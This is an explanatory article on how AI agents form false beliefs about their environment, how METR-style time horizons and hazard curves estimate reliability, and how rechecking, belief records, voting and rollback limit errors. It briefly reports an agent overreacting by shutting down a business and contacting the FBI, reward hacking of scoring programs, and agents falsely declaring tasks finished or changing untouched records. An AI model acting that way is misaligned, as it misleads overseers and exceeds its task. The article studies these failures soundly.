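Many of the failures began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent believed the goods had arrived, although they might come later that day. It told the helper program to fill the machine and got an error because the stock wasn't there. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but agents often took the error as a sign of something much worse. In the run without sales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime.

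Recovery was rare but possible. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed sales after noticing that the delivery email, which had been in its inbox for some time, was dated after its attempt to fill the machine.

A full context doesn't explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its context filled up. Across the nine models, the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped were only weakly correlated (0.17).

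All nine models are now old. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, that runs for a simulated year. The paper also warns that final results show little about why an agent succeeds or fails. A profitable agent may have held many false beliefs that happened to lose it little money.

### How newer models handle a false record

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false belief hurts more recent models by varying the agent's log and the true state of its environment independently. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with a shared database. They stopped runs just after the agent had changed the database, then made four versions of each. The change was either present or missing, and the log contained either a success message or a failure message. GPT-5.5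 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each version.

| | Success message in the log | Failure message in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |

A false success message reduced the completion rate by 17 percentage points when the change was missing, and a false failure message reduced it by about 10 points when the change was present. The pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight models tested. The wording may explain part of the pattern, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success messages were less specific.

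After a success message, the two models repeated the request in 53% of runs if the change was missing, but in only 10% if it was present. They therefore did not simply trust the log, and must often have noticed that something was wrong. This is better than we would expect from the older logs, although the false message still did considerable harm.

The researchers also counted mismatches that arose without their interference, in a benchmark where agents fill in a plan such as a week of meals. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished. In 393 of these, or 37%, the plan contained a wrong value that a success message had confirmed. The messages correctly confirmed that the software had saved the value, but not that the value was right. On AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 successful changes they checked had taken effect. The mismatch rate evidently depends heavily on the environment.

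### A checking procedure

A developer can test an agent's beliefs directly in an environment that records its true state:

1. List the facts that later actions depend on, and write a question for each that the environment's records can answer, such as "Who received the message?" or "Which folder is the terminal in?"
2. At regular intervals, copy the agent's context and put the questions to the copy, while the original run continues undisturbed.
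3. Look up the true answers for the same moment in the environment's own records.
4. For each fact, note the first step at which the agent's answer differs from the record, the first observation that contradicted the agent, and the step at which it corrected itself, if it did.

The questions should go to a copy of the agent because they could change the run. Asking who received a message may prompt the agent to check, just as Serval's reminders corrected the count. For the same reason, the wording should not hint at the answer.

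In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on small models they had trained for simulated household tasks. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a key was in a box. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes", then subtracted how strongly it favoured "yes" when asked the same question without any history, to remove any general preference for one answer.

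They applied the method to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation, and asked each question at three moments. Before the action, the agent had no strong belief either way. After the action but before its result, it had a strong but wrong expectation. Seeing the result weakened this expectation slightly but did not correct it. Success rates rose markedly when the researchers added a description of the true state, so the false belief had been a large part of the problem. Because they selected only cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, the experiment does not show how often this happens.

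The true answers have to come from the environment, because neither the agent nor its transcript is reliable. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total on every turn. One family of models improved at first but filled its context sooner, while the thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Zhao and colleagues gave a second model the first part of each coding run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. It recognised only 18% of unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements.

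In the four examples below, the same comparison reveals quite different problems.

| Run | Agent's belief | Recorded state | Evidence against the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device assignment in ServiceNow | The employee's clearance is unchanged | One level lower | None during the run |
| Website in the wrong folder | The terminal is in the repository | It is still in the original folder | An error message 21 steps later |
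| Vending machine | The order has arrived | It is still on its way | An error when filling the machine |
| Alex Turner | Alex has received the question | A different colleague has received it | Two observations, neither acted on |

The agent in the ServiceNow example lacked an observation it needed, but the agent in the last example had the evidence and did not use it. More observations of the same kind might not have helped there. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) draws a similar distinction and uses "state drift" for cases where the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on an old or incomplete version. Such judgements are hard to automate. When LLMs from two different families labelled the same cases, their agreement was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program should therefore compare the answers with the records wherever possible, leaving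 only the unclear cases to a person or an LLM.

*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) compares an agent's beliefs with the true state one field at a time and reports how accurate they are at the end of the run. For deciding how long an agent may run, it is more useful to estimate how often its beliefs become wrong and how often they are corrected.

Suppose a developer checks one belief at every step of many runs. The belief is true at the start of 1,200 steps and becomes false during 12 of them, so the error rate is about 0.01. It is false at the start of another 80 steps, and the agent corrects it during 8 of them, so the repair rate is about 0.1. If these rates stay constant, the belief will be false about 9% of the time in long runs, as calculated earlier. If the developer checks less often, they will miss errors that arise and disappear between checks, so their estimates of both rates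 will be too low.

An agent may also answer a question correctly and then act as if something else were true, as in cases of state drift. Comparing its answers with its next actions can reveal this. If an agent says that an order is still on its way and then tells the helper program to put the goods in the machine, the action is better evidence of what it is relying on.

The questions can reveal only errors that the developer thought to ask about, and few people would think to ask whether the agent had renamed its own account. To catch such surprises, the developer can have the agent list everything it has changed so far, then compare that list with the environment's log of changes. In the Alex Turner run, the log would have contained only two entries, both of them mistakes.

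## Estimating how often agents succeed as tasks get longer

Comparing an agent's beliefs with the records of its environment can show why a run went wrong. Someone deciding how long a task to give an agent also needs to know how often runs fail at each task length. The most widely used estimates come from METR, which relates an agent's success rate to how long the tasks take people.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

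METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

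The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. In a note from March 2026, METR gives a formula that can be rewritten as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For any other success rate *s*, the longest permitted task is

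t = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 30 minutes.

Because one curve is fitted to tasks of every length, failures on very short tasks affect the 50% horizon. In an example from METR's note, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's record. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it stayed high for longer. Without them the curve fell more steeply, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

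### Estimates in late 2026

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold a year.

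The agents did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so a time horizon measured on checkable tasks may be far too long for work that a program can't check.

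Long horizons are also difficult to measure. Before the update, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Its suite at the time, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 3 hours to over 12. The November update added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Two timed attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

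Several reanalyses have tested how much the older estimates depend on particular choices, such as which tasks to include. Removing the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might reduce the model's horizon by 25% to 40%, although the correction is very uncertain.

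Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. This uncertainty matters more to a manager choosing which tasks to delegate, who needs the actual horizon, than to someone forecasting progress, who can rely on the trend.

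Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted results from 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did.

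### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The 50% horizon is the easiest point on the curve to estimate, but few people would delegate work to an agent that fails half the time. Anyone who wants to know the task lengths for 90% or 99% success has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is a constant hazard rate, and it turns the 50% horizon into a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

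chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

The p^t law can also be applied with t measured in the minutes a human would need for the task, instead of in steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of one day then has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work and a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. For an 80% chance of success, a task can be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For 90% it can be about a seventh as long, and for 99% about a seventieth.

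Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results about as well as the log-logistic, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32. People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data might mix people of different ability.

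In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a shape *k*:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

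These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a constant hazard, but *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard fell as the task went on. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every length, while *k* barely changed.

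The human figure is a reason for caution about the Weibull curve's predictions for short tasks. With *k* = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the curve implies that people fail at least a tenth of tasks longer than about half a minute, which seems too pessimistic for professional engineers.

### An agent with a ten-hour horizon

The table assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. It compares a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with the typical *k* for agents, and a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. This slope is realistic, since METR's results imply a slope of about 0.84 when one slope is fitted to all models.

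| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task for 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Longest task for 90% success | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Longest task for 80% success | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 46 min |
| Success at 5 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| Success at 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success at 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |

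For the Weibull curve, the permitted length is t = h × (log₂(1/s))^(1/k), and setting *k* to 1 gives the formula for a constant hazard. For 90% success, log₂(1/0.9) is 0.152, and multiplying that by 600 minutes gives 91 minutes at a constant hazard. If *k* is 0.6, raising 0.152 to the power 1/0.6 before multiplying gives 26 minutes.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost identical between 5 and 20 hours, and most of the information about the agent comes from tasks near its horizon. But their 99% horizons, the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, differ by a factor of nearly four. The size of this gap depends on the fitted slopes, and in another comparison Ord cites, the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fitted METR's data slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible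 before seeing the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

More data of the same kind would not easily settle the question. On one-minute tasks, this agent would fail 0.1% of the time under a constant hazard, 0.6% under the log-logistic curve and 1.5% under the Weibull curve. Even if all 228 tasks in METR's suite took one minute, the agent would be expected to fail roughly zero, one or three of them, respectively, so a single faulty task could change the answer. For similar reasons, METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most very short, and the results would be sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

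The constant-hazard curve gives the longest task length at 90% success but the lowest chance of finishing a 40-hour task, so no single curve is the cautious choice at every length. Someone who needs 90% reliability and has no other evidence should use the 26-minute figure. Someone deciding whether a 40-hour attempt is worth its cost should allow for a success rate as low as 6%.

It is better to test the agent directly at the length and reliability required. If it completes 29 independent, representative tasks in a row, its success rate on such tasks is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would require 299 in a row. These tests don't require any assumption about how success changes with task length, but their results are reliable only if the chosen tasks represent the agent's actual work.

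Making tasks shorter may also help less than all three formulas suggest. Most of the permitted lengths for 90% and 99% success are under 40 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that fails 5% of half-hour tasks might also fail nearly 5% of three-minute tasks.

### Falling hazard across tasks and within a run

METR's data contain only the final result of each run and don't record when during a run an agent went wrong. The curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, so Hamilton's result doesn't show that an agent that has worked for five hours without failing is less likely to fail in the sixth.

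A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 4 hours on half of the tasks and 36 hours on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on about 50% of ten-hour tasks. Its success rates at 5, 20 and 40 hours are 66%, 36% and 23%. These are within about three percentage points of both the Weibull and the log-logistic curves.

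The average hazard in this example falls from nearly 10% per hour to about 2%, only because the runs still going are increasingly those on easy tasks. Of the 20-hour tasks the agent completes, 96% are easy ones. On a hard task, the agent is as likely to fail in the sixth hour as in the first, so a manager who relaxed the checks after five good hours would be relying on an improvement that hadn't occurred. The mixture also predicts 90% success on tasks of 68 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for the Weibull, although the two curves are very similar at longer lengths.

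Results on individual tasks suggest that this kind of mixing matters a great deal. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If each task had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% success rate therefore depended mostly on which tasks GPT-5 could do, and much less on chance mistakes in particular runs.

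Rerunning a failed task helps if the failure was bad luck, but not if the agent always fails that task. Recognising such tasks in advance would be more useful than knowing precisely how the average success rate changes with task length.

Evidence on how the hazard changes during a run is mixed. In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, many models became less accurate as a run went on, so their hazard rose. But in the failed coding runs studied by Zhao and colleagues, the decisive error typically came in the first third. Finding out whether a particular agent becomes more or less reliable as it works requires step-by-step records.

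### Success rates in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures agents on tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. In October, agents completed without anyone stepping in an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cautions that the mix of tasks also changed. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

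Success varied far more with the type of work than with the length of the task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%. If the risk of failure per unit of length had been constant, the rate would have fallen to about 21%. A manager at OpenAI could therefore probably predict success better from the type of task than from its length, at least within this range of lengths.

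If a log-logistic curve describes both groups of tasks, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's delegated work is a little over two hours. On METR's benchmark, the horizon for similar models appears to be about a working week. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but curve fitting is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. The models could still be useful, but someone would have to check or finish their work.

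METR gives several reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. It bases its human completion times on people new to the task, so a ten-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. In follow-up work, agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

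The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with horizons based on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available at the start of September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is plausible, since the log-logistic curve through the company's two groups of tasks gives about 16 minutes.

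One of the three objections Naam's essay takes up is that the benchmark horizons are not direct measurements. Naam derived them from scores on Epoch's index, which may not convert reliably into hours. A faulty conversion could account for part of the gap, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to account for all of it. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. That might mean the best agents do better in real work, but it can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than the benchmark predicts.

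The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes delegate work that nobody could complete, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, this makes the 80% horizon nearly six times shorter, even though the agent's ability hasn't changed. If 20% or more are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any length. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, so this effect changes its horizons much less.

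Naam's ratios therefore probably exaggerate the difference in what agents can do. They are still relevant to delegation, because a manager has to deal with unclear and impossible tasks too. Naam's practical conclusion, that companies should use records of real work wherever such records exist, holds despite all three objections.

### Causes and costs of failure

A success curve can't show how many failures come from errors in the agent's world model. An agent that doesn't know how to write a fast sorting routine and an agent that writes one in the wrong folder both score zero. More frequent checks could prevent the second failure, but the first task needs a more capable model or a person who can do the work. GPT-5's consistent failures on a third of the tasks near its horizon could come from missing skills or from a false assumption it makes on every attempt.

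A developer can separate the two causes by running the same tasks with and without a description of the environment's true state, as Gupta and colleagues did when they added a log of database changes. Failures that disappear when the agent has the description were due at least partly to missing or false information. The rest may come from a lack of skill, or from an agent that ignores correct information.

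The curve also gives every failure the same weight. On METR's scale, an agent that stops after a minute and reports that it can't do the task gets the same score as one that deletes the database. Successful runs can cause harm too, because a scoring program that checks only the requested result can pass an agent that also changed records nobody asked it to touch. Two agents with the same ten-hour horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they do when they work unchecked.

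## Stopping errors from building up during a run

The simplest way to correct an agent during a run is to have it look at its environment again before it acts. If that isn't enough, the builder can keep the agent's beliefs in a separate record, have the model vote on each step, or return the run to an earlier point.

### Looking again before acting

Before taking an action that would be hard to reverse, the agent lists the facts the action depends on and reads each one from its original source. In the ServiceNow example, the agent would have seen the lower clearance if it had read User X's record between the two assignments, which would have taken one extra tool call.

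A standard puzzle in decision theory shows when it is worth checking again before acting. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The player can listen for it, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one reading, the player is 85% sure, and opening a door loses 6.5 points on average. A second, matching reading raises this to 97%, and opening the door then gains 6.7 points on average.

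*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on this puzzle. In all 40 episodes, the model opened a door after a single reading, and it was right in 32. It did no better when it kept a written summary of its beliefs. When an outside program calculated the probabilities for it, the model listened again 1.45 times on average and was right in 38 episodes. In a second run of the same setup, it was right in only 21 of 25 episodes, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

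Looking again is useless if the agent doesn't use what it finds. In another version, the agent could listen, but the program never updated the probabilities. The agent was right in 1 of 25 episodes, and in 23 it was still listening when time ran out.

In the tiger puzzle, listening again helps because the error in each listen is independent of the others. An agent that rereads an outdated price list gets the same wrong price every time, so it should ask the supplier instead. Someone else may also change a record between the agent's check and its action. Some software guards against this by accepting the agent's change only if the record still holds the value the agent read.

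### Clearing wrong statements from the context

After the agent finds a mistake, the wrong statement stays in its context and can influence later steps. The builder can delete the statement or add a correction. Serval's reminders of the true count worked without deleting anything, so adding a correction is the safer option to try first.

Deleting parts of an agent's history can remove information it needs. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested PACE, which keeps past steps in more or less detail depending on how relevant they seem to the next action. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks, the model Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 44% of the time with its full history and 17% with PACE.

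A cleaned context also has to match the environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point after a failed attempt. GPT-5.4 completed 88% of the paper's tasks when the system restored both its files and its context. It completed 66% when the system restored only the files, so the failed attempt stayed in the context. When the system restored only the context, it completed 44%, less than the 62% it completed when it carried on without going back. The restored context described the files as they were before the failed attempt, so restoring it gave the agent false beliefs.

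### Keeping beliefs in a separate record

An agent's beliefs are normally scattered through its context, where an old statement can remain after a newer one contradicts it. Several research groups have therefore had agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs and update it after every observation.

**A checked text record.** In Progression of States, a method from Luo and colleagues, the agent keeps a text record of the relevant objects, their condition and how they are related, with a source and a confidence level for each condition and relation. The record also lists what the agent still has to find out and achieve. After each action the agent drafts an update, and a separate call to the same model looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. The agent then revises the draft before it chooses its next action. The method needs no training and no model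 of the environment in advance.

The method also detects runs that have stopped making progress. Over a window of recent steps, it calculates

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

*P* is the share of open items that stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the relevant part of the record returned to an earlier state. If every item stayed open and 80% of the steps made no progress, the score is 0.2 or lower. The method calculates separate scores for facts to find out and goals to achieve, and uses the lower one. When the score falls below a threshold, the agent receives an instruction suited to the problem, such as to break a repeating cycle or return to a neglected item.

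Luo and colleagues compared this method with plain history and four other ways of managing context, using three recent models on four benchmarks. The method did best in every case. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent diagnosed 39% of software faults fully correctly, compared with 24% with plain history and 28% with the best alternative. The gains were smaller for models that already did well. On simulated household tasks, GLM-5.3's score rose only from 93% to 97%.

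Much of the benefit came from checking the record for consistency. Without that check, all three models scored within about two percentage points of plain history on LOCA-Bench. The method used five times as many tokens as plain history on the fault-diagnosis tasks. Removing the check on those tasks saved 36% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. The check can't find a false belief that no observation contradicts, such as the belief that X's clearance was unchanged.

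**Beliefs with stated certainty.** *Agent-BRACE* splits the agent into two small models. One writes claims about the environment and gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". The other uses these claims and the latest observation to choose an action, without seeing the earlier history. Training rewards the first model for claims that match the simulator's true state, so the builder needs a simulator that reveals that state. The builder also specifies in advance what the claims must cover, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying.

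Across three text adventure games, the 4-billion-parameter version won 79% of games, compared with 74% for the same model trained to choose actions directly. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73% and 58%. The larger version won 65% when it could use only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", which suggests that the intermediate labels were useful. On the cooking game, however, the larger version with all its labels did worse than direct training.

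The labels are not reliable probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps, but that is still worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would score. This is partly because the scoring treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, although more than half of the claims with that label were true. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time.

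The external filter that helped GPT-4o with the tiger puzzle is a program that applies the exact rule for updating a belief state and shows the LLM only the resulting probabilities. The builder has to supply a full model of the environment, including the probability of every next state and every observation for every action. This is easy for a puzzle with two doors, but larger environments have many more states. On a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, the filter had to track 64 possible states, and thirty yes-or-no facts would produce more than a billion. The filter also did not measurably improve the average score on the network task.

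The filter's estimates are also only as accurate as its model. If the builder of the ServiceNow agent didn't know about the workflow that lowers clearances, the filter would give a lower clearance a probability of zero, and no number of success messages would change that.

**Beliefs without text.** Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAMB* that repeatedly rewriting beliefs as text can lose evidence or settle on one explanation too early. Their agent stores its beliefs as lists of numbers instead. One list holds information that all hypotheses share, and others represent competing hypotheses, such as different places a laptop might be. The system revises each hypothesis based partly on how well that hypothesis predicted the latest result.

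With an 8-billion-parameter model, this agent completed 84% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, compared with 73% for Gemini 3 Flash with plain history. Gemini did better on household tasks, completing 98% to the agent's 93%. A drawback of such an agent is that reviewers can't read its beliefs.

| Method | Test | Success | Best alternative tested | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
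| Checked text record (Luo and colleagues) | Software faults | 39% | 28% | No environment model |
| Certainty labels (*Agent-BRACE*, 4B) | Three text games | 79% | 74% | Simulator that reveals the true state, for training |
| Beliefs without text (Ding and colleagues) | ScienceWorld | 84% | 73% | Simulator labels and expert demonstrations, for training |
| External filter (Chattopadhayay and Halder) | Tiger puzzle | 95% | 80% | Full model of the environment |

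The tests differ too much to rank the methods by success rate. For builders with a strong model and no simulator, the checked text record is the most practical of the four, provided it outperforms plain history by enough to justify the extra tokens.

### Splitting the task and voting on each step

Voting reduces the error rate of each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

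Meyerson and colleagues made a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the prompt for the following move. No call included the longer history, so earlier errors couldn't cause self-conditioning.

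For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a single vote per move would leave practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The researchers chose three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

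For a task of *s* steps, the computation needed grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps. At this error rate, making the task a thousand times longer raises the required lead by just one vote.

The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds to settle.

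The method depends on knowing how to divide the task. The researchers supplied the strategy, and with it each call could work out the next move from the current positions alone. Few office tasks are like this, because much of the state is hidden and the next step often depends on what the last one revealed. Giving each call a larger subtask doesn't solve this problem, because calls then vote for the same answer only if their whole sequences of moves match. By the researchers' formula, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the solution cost about 17,000 times as much.

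Voting also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Otherwise, more voting makes the result worse. If the model has only a 40% chance of being right on a particular move and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. On the puzzle, the model answered the same 10,000 sampled moves twice and got none of them wrong both times, so its errors were close to independent. But a mistake in the context that all the votes share, such as an outdated price, can still make them all wrong.

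### Returning to a saved state

Undoing damage is sometimes easier than repairing it. AgentRewind records the agent's context and the files in its working folder before every call to the model. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point from a list and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note.

To test this, Zhuang and colleagues created MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program describes the first unmet requirement. A run ends when the agent meets all the requirements or fails on the same one five times in a row.

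| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 62% | 34% |
| Carries on, while a safety model blocks risky actions | 34% | 36% |
| Starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78% | 43% |
| Can return to a saved state | 88% | 51% |

For the smaller model, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Returning to a saved state helped most on tasks that took many steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain over carrying on was only about 4 percentage points.

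In one task, three agents each had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged files. A wrong setting caused the catalogue program to overwrite those files. One agent carried on but could not recreate the originals exactly. Another started again, which recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. The third returned to the point just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task.

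These tests favour saved states because many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, and because a program alerts the agent when its work is wrong. In the failed coding runs studied by Zhao and colleagues, the first visible sign of trouble typically came about nine steps after the decisive error, so an agent without such a program may keep building on a mistake for some time. Zhuang and colleagues also set no limit on tokens or time, and they don't report how much of either the extra attempts used.

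A restore affects only what the system has saved, which for AgentRewind is one folder and the agent's context. Suppose a purchasing agent pays a supplier, runs into a problem and returns to a point before the payment. The payment still stands, but the restored context has no record of it, so the agent may pay again. To prevent this, the builder can keep a list of outside actions where a restore can't erase it, and show it to the agent after every restore. A payment service that rejects a second request with the same reference number also helps. If the folder is shared, a restore would delete any files that colleagues had added since the state was saved.

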